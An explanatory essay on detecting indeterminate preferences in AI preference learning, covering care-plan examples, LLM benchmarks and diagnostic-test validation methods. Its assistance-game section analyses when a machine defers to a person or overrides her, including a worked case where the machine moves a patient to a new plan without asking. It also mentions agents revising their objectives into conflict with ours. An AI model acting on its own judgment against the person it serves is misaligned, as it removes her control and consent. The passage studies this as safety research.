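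Other representations produce different errors. CP-nets, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among the alternatives to reward functions, record which value of a feature a person prefers when everything else stays the same. A CP-net with only "more health is better" and "more autonomy is better" would be too strict in the same way as the conflict model in the kidney study, and would leave plans A and C unranked.

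### What is lost if the answers become ties

Suppose the hospital records the patient's three "cannot compare" answers as ties. The first tie implies a weight of 0.50, the second 0.42 and the third 0.58. No single weight fits all three, so a standard learner will estimate a weight near 0.50 and treat the other two answers as errors. When plan A has a health score of 9.5, the learner will value A at 6.25 and plan B at 5.5, and recommend A to a patient who has said she cannot compare them.

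The learner could avoid this by counting small differences in utility as ties. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has one utility function but cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than a threshold. With a weight of 0.5 and a threshold between 0.75 and 1, this model fits all five of the patient's answers. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this limited discernment from incomparability, which comes from having several utility functions.

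A comparison between more similar plans could separate the two explanations. If one plan scores (7, 5) and the other (5, 6), the first is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so a patient with that range of weights prefers it. But a patient with a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75 would value the plans at 6 and 5.5, and could not tell them apart. This comparison can rule out only a fixed threshold, because a threshold that grew in the right proportion as the plans became less alike would produce the same answers as a range of weights.

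### The assistance game

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need to represent incomplete preferences to be safe. They use the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced to study when a machine will accept human control. The machine's only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can carry out a new option, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the new option or switches the machine off. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first gives the machine a set of comparisons to learn from.

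If a person never makes mistakes, the machine does at least as well by deferring to her as by acting alone. If she sometimes chooses wrongly and the machine is certain about what she wants, it always does better by ignoring her. A machine that is uncertain about her preferences may still defer. Suppose a new option is equally likely to be 2 points better or 1 point worse than the present one. Acting gains 0.5 points on average. Deferring gains 0.55 if she chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, but only 0.4 if she does so 60 percent of the time.

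Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that used only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while machines that accounted for uncertainty in their estimates sometimes did.

Forced choices matter here because they can make a rational person look error-prone. Suppose the patient has to choose between plans she cannot compare and draws a new weight each time, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of τ. If the plans differ by Δh in health and Δa in autonomy, the difference in value between them varies from one choice to the next with a standard deviation of

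τ × |Δh − Δa|.

If τ is 0.05, this is 0.4 for plans A and B, and less for plans that are more alike. Each answer follows from a weight she accepts, but a machine that assumes one utility function will count many of these answers as mistakes.

Now suppose she is on plan B, and the machine could move her to plan A with a health score of 8.5. It has learned from forced choices and is certain that her weight is 0.5, so it values the new plan at 5.75 and B at 5.5. It predicts that she would accept the new plan about 72 percent of the time. Deferring to her is therefore worth 5.68 on average and acting alone is worth 5.75, so the machine moves her without asking.

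The machine could have learned the range of the person's utility functions if she had been able to answer "cannot compare". Benavoli and colleagues assume, as in Bewley's theory, that she keeps what she has unless the new option is better on all her utility functions. The machine then compares its actions on each function separately.

| Action | Value at a weight of 0.4 | Value at a weight of 0.6 |
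|---|---|---|
| Move her to the improved plan A | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Leave her on plan B | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Defer to her (she keeps B) | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Moving her is better at one weight and worse at the other, so the machine cannot rank its actions either. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it therefore takes no action. However, their theorem shows only that acting alone is not better than deferring. Deferring is not better either, so a machine allowed to pick any action that no other action beats might still move her without asking. Safety depends on an additional rule to do nothing when the options are unranked, and this rule is safe only if doing nothing is harmless. If the patient is not yet on either plan, doing nothing leaves her untreated.

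The argument also doesn't show that incomplete preferences are always necessary. The machine that always ignores the patient has no uncertainty, and an uncertain machine may defer to her even if it mistakes her indecision for error. A "cannot compare" option removes one source of apparent mistakes, which gives an uncertain machine more reason to defer, but it doesn't solve the problem of real mistakes. By the same theorem, a machine that is certain about all her utility functions still does better by ignoring her if she is prone to error.

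### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise when options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, because of how the agents handle multiple objectives. One common method is to combine the objectives in a weighted sum. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, gives each possible path a score that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the path with the best score. Like a reward model, a weighted sum gives each option a single number, so any two options are either ranked or equal.

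Pareto optimisation keeps the objectives separate but, as with the care plans, it can retain two options whether they are incommensurable, equally good or clearly ranked. In Wang's example, it could retain both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each is better on some objective.

Wang thinks this matters because many values have no exact exchange rate. Even if all ethicists agreed on which values count and accepted several ways of weighting them, an agent with one fixed set of weights would treat a choice they all considered hard as settled.

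As a remedy, Wang proposes giving an agent several scoring functions with slightly different weights and requiring them to be unanimous. This produces the same four verdicts as a learned range of weights. The design draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who picture the rankings a person could reasonably hold as jurors in her head. Wang does not test the remedy.

The remedy depends on where the weights come from. If a developer gave every patient scoring functions with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent would wrongly flag plans A and B for someone with a definite weight of 0.57. The agent would need to learn each patient's range, but Wang doubts that surveys with an "incommensurable" option could provide the data, because most people cannot reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments support this only in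 part. Their subjects said "I don't know" when they only lacked information, as Wang would expect, but they seemed to recognise indifference.

The learner that fits several utility functions suggests a strong reply to Wang's main argument. Pareto optimisation fails in these examples because its objectives are features of the options, such as health and autonomy. If its objectives are instead the patient's utility functions at the two ends of her range, plan A is worth 5.0 and 6.0, plan B 5.8 and 5.2, and plan C 4.6 and 4.4. Pareto optimisation then removes C and keeps A and B, which matches her preferences. For a patient with a weight of 0.7, the two functions are the same, and only A remains. If her weight is 0.5, A and B have identical values, so the agent can report that they are equal.

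An optimiser can therefore recognise incommensurability if it has the right objectives. Wang's conclusion holds for agents whose objectives are fixed features or a single weighted sum, including many current systems, but it doesn't follow from optimisation itself. Wang's own remedy also consists of optimisers. The difficulty is getting evidence about which trade-offs a person has left open.

Wang also argues that recognising a hard choice is not enough to resolve it. A person can reflect until she forms a preference, and may change her priorities along the way, but no known AI agent can revise its own objectives as independently. An agent can instead hand the choice back or pick at random. Handing it back is impractical for a self-driving car that has to react at once, and picking at random seems wrong for a choice as serious as the one facing Sartre's student. If agents could revise their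 own objectives, they might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

### Language models and questions without an answer

A language model could in principle report a missing preference without special training, since it can write "this cannot be determined". Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this when they should. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B lists of preferences, then asked questions that the lists either settled or left open. The developers have since released stronger models, so the paper's failure rates may be out of date.

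| Question | Why it may have no answer | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a person rank an item? | The item is not on her list | Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to answer anyway |
| Which of two items does she prefer? | Neither is on her list | They often assumed an order, such as alphabetical |
| Which of two bundles does she prefer? | Her ranking of single items does not settle it | All four almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item |
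| Does she prefer one item to another, given some of her other comparisons? | No chain of comparisons connects them | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered anyway; the other two often missed chains that did exist |

When the lists settled the answer, the models made no errors on questions about one person's ranking of 50 items and were right at least 96 percent of the time with 100 items. With 200 items, accuracy ranged from 45 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the question. When the lists left the answer open, accuracy was much lower, and close to zero in several settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B never reported that the answer was open in 60 bundle comparisons. The gap stayed about the same when Hosseini and colleagues accepted answers that stated their assumptions, so strict marking alone does not explain the low scores.

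Models recognised open questions more often when the question ended with "if known", and especially when they could pick "there is not enough information to decide" from a list. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also picked that option for some questions that did have an answer. Letting the models write and run code did not help with the bundles, because they built the same assumptions into their programs.

However, these questions are open because information is missing, not because someone lacks a preference. Suppose someone ranks four books from first to fourth, and we ask whether she would rather have the first and fourth or the second and third. Her ranking doesn't settle this, but she may know the answer immediately. If a model replies "not enough information", its answer is correct given only the ranking, but it doesn't show whether she has a preference between the two pairs.

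In another part of the benchmark, everyone has complete preferences but no solution meets the stated conditions. For example, suppose two doctors and two hospitals are all indifferent between their possible partners, and an assignment fails if any doctor and hospital not matched to each other like each other at least as much as their actual partners. Every possible assignment then fails. Hosseini and colleagues found that models became better at recognising such problems when they could return an empty answer, but the models then also gave empty answers to problems that had a solution.

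Hosseini and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation, co-written by two of them, that is closer to the case of a single undecided person. It found that models do not reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices. But a model that did would be predicting when people decline to choose, whatever their reason.

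## Checking a detector without ground-truth labels

No dataset records which preferences are truly indeterminate, so a developer cannot count a detector's mistakes. But acting on an unchecked detector can change a dataset a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Whether this improved the dataset depends on how many of the removed annotators were careless rather than undecided.

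### Simulated people

A developer can write a program that answers like the patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and so know for certain that her preferences do not settle the choice between the care plans. But the program also has to specify what she does when she must choose, and this can affect the detector's result. For example, a detector might ask the same question four times and flag the choice if she picks each plan at least once.

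| Simulated patient | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Clear preference, 2% errors | 8% |
| Indifferent, tosses a coin | 87.5% |
| Indeterminate, tosses a coin | 87.5% |
| Indeterminate, takes the plan her doctor always mentions first | 0% |

The detector finds 87.5 percent of the simulated indeterminate patients if they all toss coins, but 44 percent if half of them follow their doctors. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the simulation does not show how many real cases the detector would find.

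Simulations are more useful for ruling detectors out than for showing that they work. A detector that fails with simulated people, who follow simple rules and never get bored, is unlikely to do better with real ones. Success is weaker evidence, especially if the same team wrote both the detector and the simulated people. Benavoli and colleagues' simulated chooser, for example, followed exactly the rule that their learner assumed.

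Researchers could also give real people a task with a deliberate gap in its instructions. Volunteers might choose care plans for an imaginary client who wants health to count for between 40 and 60 percent of the decision and has no view on where in that range. The researchers would then know which choices the client's instructions leave open, and the volunteers' choices would still reflect real lapses and habits. However, people may notice a gap in someone else's instructions more easily than one in their own preferences.

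### Clear and hard cases

Researchers can safely assume the answer to some choices, so any flag on those choices is a false alarm. For example, nearly everyone prefers a plan that is better on both health and autonomy, and two identical plans must be equally good.

Economists use similar checks when they ask people to value things that have no market price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied them to six language models that advised a household on taxes for cleaner water. One basic check was whether a model recommended the tax less often as the amount rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, recommending the tax in all 600 first-round answers, even when it was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. We can tell this is bad advice without knowing the true value of clean water.

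Testing a detector only on clear choices can make it look better than it is. Suppose it raises false alarms on 2 percent of clear choices and 30 percent of close ones. If 40 percent of the settled choices that patients face are close, its overall false-alarm rate is about 13 percent, compared with 2 percent in a test on clear choices alone.

Known positives are much harder to find. A panel can select choices that seem hard, but a particular patient may find them easy. The content of a choice is also an unreliable guide. Ghafouri and colleagues treated greetings as giving annotators no basis for a preference, but an annotator may be indifferent between two greetings, in which case the detector should not flag her choice. Hard cases can therefore show that a detector reacts to the right sort of decision, but they cannot be used to measure its sensitivity, the share of indeterminate preferences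 it finds.

### Agreement between unlike signals

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as courtesy, which they cannot observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring several traits, each by several methods. They discuss a 1934 study in which classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly measured something else, perhaps how much the classmates liked each child.

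A measure can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of something different. Three parts of a social intelligence test, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness. These results gave little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

We can apply Campbell and Fiske's four criteria to indeterminacy and noise, measuring each through both choices and self-reports.

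| Criterion | What it requires of a detector |
|---|---|
| Different measures of one trait agree | Failed small improvements correlate with reports of being unable to rank the options |
| They agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method | That correlation is higher than the one between failed improvements and reported inattention |
| They agree more than measures that share only a method | It is also higher than the one between failed improvements and mistakes on clear choices |
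| The traits are related in the same way under every method | Indeterminacy, noise and ignorance show the same pattern of correlations in choices and in reports |

The third criterion is the hardest to meet, and Campbell and Fiske think most measures of individual differences fail it. It matters here because a careless person will both make mistakes on clear choices and reject small improvements. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, reported incompleteness matched other people's reversals, which meets the first criterion, but close calls could also produce that match.

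Raw agreement should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. People and models were both unanimous or both divided on 61 percent of Singh and Pakrashi's pictures of faces. But people were unanimous on 28 percent of the pictures and models on 56 percent, so they would have matched on about 47 percent even if their responses were unrelated.

### Later behaviour

One could also check a detector by testing whether it predicts what people do later. Economists call this criterion validity when they compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. An obvious outcome for a detector to predict is whether a patient reverses her choice after she has had time to reflect.

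A detector can easily predict who will later reverse their answers without detecting unsettled preferences. Suppose everyone has a settled preference, but half of people misreport it 2 percent of the time and the other half misreport it 30 percent of the time. A detector flags anyone who gives two different answers to the same question. When researchers ask the question twice more, 39 percent of the flagged people give two different answers again, compared with 18 percent of the others. The detector predicts these reversals because the people it flags are mostly those who misreport often.

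Careful reflection should reduce this noise, but it can also lead someone to discover a preference she already had. A more informative test would be whether people's choices converge after reflection. Suppose a hospital randomly gives each patient either the recovery leaflet or the home leaflet. Among the patients the detector flags, 70 percent choose plan A after the recovery leaflet and 30 percent after the home leaflet. A month later, these patients all study the same full description of both plans and choose again. If the leaflets had only hidden settled preferences, the two groups should move towards the same rate of choosing plan A. If the gap stays near 40 percentage points, the leaflet may have determined what these patients now want.

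A lasting gap could also mean that patients remember their first answer and want to seem consistent. If the gap closes, the full description may have pushed everyone towards the same plan. The test is still useful for comparing detectors, because a gap that lasts longer among flagged patients than among others is hard to explain by noise alone.

### Estimating accuracy from two imperfect detectors

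Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how medical researchers can estimate the sensitivity and specificity of two tests when neither is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Researchers can estimate both by giving the two tests to two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease.

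Within a population, two tests can give four combinations of results. The four frequencies add up to 1, so only three are independent, which makes six for two populations. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences (the shares of people with the disease). The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, and that the tests' errors are independent once we know whether a person has the disease. The chance that both tests are positive is then

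p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

where p is the prevalence, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district study and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of infections. The sanatorium study's researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and found that the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of those cases.

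Suppose a hospital has two detectors, one that flags patients who change their answers and one that flags patients who answer slowly. The hospital runs both detectors on 1,000 routine decisions and 1,000 major ones.

| Decisions | Both flag | Only switching | Only slowness | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 57 | 113 | 93 | 737 |
| Major | 198 | 182 | 102 | 518 |

The switching detector flags 17 percent of routine decisions and 38 percent of major ones. The slowness detector flags 15 and 30 percent, respectively. If the detectors were unrelated, 0.17 × 0.15, or 2.55 percent, of routine decisions would be flagged by both. The observed overlap is 5.7 percent, which is 3.15 percentage points higher. For major decisions, the overlap is 19.8 percent, which is 8.4 points higher than the expected 0.38 × 0.30, or 11.4 percent.

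Let J be a detector's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is zero for a useless detector. Let r and m be the prevalences of indeterminacy in routine and major decisions, and let d = m − r. The model implies that

r(1 − r)J₁J₂ = 0.0315

m(1 − m)J₁J₂ = 0.084

dJ₁ = 0.38 − 0.17 = 0.21

dJ₂ = 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15.

Multiplying the last two equations gives d²J₁J₂ = 0.0315. Dividing the first two by this gives r(1 − r) = d² and m(1 − m) = (8/3)d². Their difference is d(1 − r − m) = (5/3)d², so r + m = 1 − (5/3)d. Combining this with m − r = d gives r = 1/2 − (4/3)d. Substituting this into r(1 − r) = d² gives d² = 0.09.

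If d is 0.3, then 10 percent of routine decisions and 40 percent of major ones are indeterminate, and J is 0.7 for switching and 0.5 for slowness. Switching then has a false-alarm rate of 0.17 − 0.1 × 0.7, or 10 percent, and a sensitivity of 80 percent. Slowness has the same false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 60 percent.

The data fit d = −0.3 equally well. With that value, 90 percent of routine decisions are indeterminate, and the switching detector has a sensitivity of 10 percent and a specificity of 20 percent. The hospital has to rule out that solution by assuming that its detectors do better than chance.

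Real frequencies also contain sampling error. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle would need about 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70 percent to within 5 percentage points. The number needed depends on the tests and prevalences, but a few hundred patients would rarely be enough.

### When both detectors respond to difficulty

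The calculation infers a hidden condition that would explain why the two detectors flag the same decisions, but it can't show whether that condition is indeterminacy or difficulty. People switch more often and answer more slowly when a choice is difficult, even if they have a settled preference.

Suppose that 10 percent of routine decisions and 40 percent of major ones are difficult, and that only 30 percent of the difficult decisions are indeterminate. Suppose also that both detectors respond only to difficulty, with the sensitivities and specificities we just calculated. The table of flags would be the same, but the hospital would mistake difficulty for indeterminacy.

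| | Hospital's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate routine decisions | 10% | 3% |
| Indeterminate major decisions | 40% | 12% |
| Correct switching flags, routine decisions | 47% | 14% |
| Correct switching flags, major decisions | 84% | 25% |
| Specificity of switching, routine decisions | 90% | 85% |
| Specificity of switching, major decisions | 90% | 68% |

The model's six unknowns can reproduce the six frequencies exactly, so its perfect fit doesn't reveal the mistake. Adding more detectors of the same kind would increase the hospital's confidence without exposing the mistake.

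Medicine has similar cases. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, note that chlamydia can cause several of the symptoms that also suggest urogenital schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection. Several symptoms can therefore suggest schistosomiasis in someone who does not have the parasite.

Correlated errors distort the results even when every test responds partly to the right condition. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, examined three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition researchers had measured separately. A model that assumed independent errors put the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54 percent, but the true figure was 42 percent. Its results also suggested classifying anyone with at least two positive tests as impaired, a rule that wrongly flagged 42 percent of unimpaired subjects and missed 30 percent of impaired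 ones. The model counts all agreement between tests as evidence of accuracy, so shared errors make the tests look more accurate than they are.

Pepe and Janes note that with three tests in one population, the data cannot show whether the errors are independent. Four tests give more observed frequencies than a model assuming independence has parameters, but the usual checks work badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to make the same errors in people with the disease. Three standard checks identified this pair in only 10 to 12 percent of datasets and wrongly identified the other two tests in 50 to 65 percent.

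Koukounari and colleagues recommend giving some participants a definitive test. No such test exists for preferences, but a hospital could include difficult choices with a known answer, such as two plans whose costs take some arithmetic to compare. If both detectors flag these choices, the hospital knows that the detectors respond to difficulty.

None of this justifies treating one signal, such as patients' own reports, as the truth. According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming tests have independent errors is still much better than assuming an imperfect test is perfect. But that advantage matters little if none of the tests measures the right condition.

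### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a detector with known error rates can be wrong about most of the decisions it flags. The share of its flags that are correct is

p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)].

The table applies this to 1,000 choices and a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

| Indeterminate choices | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
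|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The 3 percent row is realistic for simple gambles, since Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects said "I don't know" in about 3 percent of comparisons. If a developer tests the detector on a set in which half the choices are indeterminate, nine in ten of its flags will be correct. In everyday use, as few as one in five of the same detector's flags could be correct.

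Overall accuracy hides this problem. When 3 percent of choices are indeterminate, this detector classifies 90 percent of all choices correctly, while a detector that flags nothing classifies 97 percent correctly.

A developer could require two such detectors to agree before flagging a choice. If their errors are independent, both will flag 64 percent of the indeterminate choices and 1 percent of the rest. If 3 percent of choices are indeterminate, 66 percent of these joint flags are correct. But if both detectors raise false alarms on the same difficult choices, only 17 percent of the joint flags are correct, a smaller share than with one detector.

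Whether 20 percent is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only asks the patient one more question, asking 121 questions to find 24 of the 30 indeterminate choices may be acceptable. If it withholds treatment until someone has interviewed her, the 97 false alarms could do more harm than the detector prevents.

### A study to compare the detectors

Researchers could test the main signals against one another by collecting all of them from the same people on the same choices. The options should be things participants can receive, such as vouchers, so that their answers matter and researchers can easily make an option slightly better. Suppose 400 people each judge 50 pairs of vouchers, ten of each kind below.

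| Kind of pair | Example | Likely state of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A £20 restaurant voucher, or the same voucher with £5 more | Settled |
| Difficult sum | Two bundles of vouchers for one shop, with totals that differ by £2 but take effort to add up | Settled |
| Equal | Two copies of one voucher with different serial numbers | Indifferent |
| Hidden value | A concert voucher and a cookery class, with one amount hidden | Uncertain |
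| Conflict | A concert voucher and a cookery class that earlier testers found hard to rank | Indeterminate for some people |

The difficult sums help distinguish decisions that are hard to work out from decisions that a person's preferences do not settle. Anyone who wants the more valuable bundle has a settled preference, but she may answer slowly and make mistakes because the arithmetic is hard.

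Participants would attend four sessions, a week apart, in an order that varies from person to person. In one session, they would answer each question twice in the same wording, and researchers would time each answer from when the participant finished reading both options. In another, they would see each pair described in two ways, each favouring a different option. In a third, they would have separate boxes for "equally good", "I need more information" and "I cannot rank them". In the remaining session, researchers would add £1 to each option in turn and ask each of these questions twice.

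At the end, a computer picks one question and gives the participant the voucher she chose. If she skipped that question, it picks another. Participants could exploit this by skipping the pairs they like least, so the pairs should have similar total values.

The researchers would use 200 people and six pairs of each kind to set the detectors' thresholds, then test the detectors on the other 200 people and the remaining pairs. They should publish the thresholds and predictions before the test, as Alexander and Kling did with some of their predictions before their second round. To pass, a detector must flag conflict pairs at least 10 percentage points more often than pairs of any other kind. With 200 people, the standard error of each rate is at most 3.5 points, even if each person answers all four held-out pairs of a kind the same way.

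Each detector has a different weakness, so the researchers can also say in advance which result would count most strongly against it.

| Detector | Flags a pair if the participant | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Switches between identical questions | It flags difficult sums as often as conflict pairs |
| Frames | Chooses whichever option the description favours | It flags equal pairs as often as conflict pairs |
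| Opt-outs | Ticks "I cannot rank them" | It flags pairs with a hidden value as often as conflict pairs |
| Timings | Takes longer than she usually does | It flags difficult sums as often as conflict pairs |
| Improvements | Sometimes rejects the better offer, whichever option has the extra £1 | It flags equal pairs as often as conflict pairs |

The improvement rule needs both versions, with the extra £1 added to each option in turn. Someone who strongly prefers the concert will reject the cookery class even with an extra £1, but the detector will not flag her because she will not reject the concert when the £1 is added to it.

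Mistakes on the clear pairs measure noise, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with only the people who made none. If the detector no longer passes, it is probably detecting carelessness. The researchers could also ask everyone to reconsider the held-out pairs a month later, and check whether the description a participant saw first still affects her choice more often on flagged pairs than on others.

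Researchers could use the same answers to test signals from reward models. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models would fail as a detector if it shrank on the conflict pairs as researchers added training data, even though just as many participants still said they could not rank those pairs. Disagreement between people would fail if it was highest on pairs where each person gave the same answer every time they were asked.

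If none of the five detectors passed, the reason might be that most people have settled preferences even about concerts and cookery classes. The researchers would then need to test the detectors on harder choices before rejecting them all.

### If every signal agreed

If all five detectors passed and flagged mostly the same pairs, noise, difficulty, indifference and missing information would be poor explanations for the flags. But a participant could still have a ranking that she is unable to work out, like the patient who keeps misjudging her correct weight of 0.5. Every signal in the study comes from what people choose, say or do, so none can distinguish her from someone with no ranking if both behave the same way and describe their experience the same way.

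The study would also reveal little about gaps in people's preferences that produce no signal. Someone who always picks the first voucher on the page may answer quickly and consistently, and never tick "I cannot rank them". If the detectors all miss her, their agreement will make her preference look settled. Changing the order of the vouchers would expose this habit, but the researchers can design such a test only for habits they have thought of.

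Tests can also agree with one another and still have large errors in what they are supposed to measure. The two newest models in Alexander and Kling's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of economic logic that the researchers could score. Yet for a household earning $75,000, their estimates of the value of cleaner water were about four and six times the average that people gave in the original survey. A set of detectors could likewise rank decisions correctly from most to least settled but greatly overestimate how many are indeterminate.

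Error rates measured on voucher choices may not apply to care plans. A patient choosing between health and independence may answer more carefully than someone choosing between a concert and a cookery class, but she may also be frightened, tired or anxious to please her doctor. A hospital would have to include clear choices and difficult sums among its own questions, and reset its thresholds using its patients' answers.
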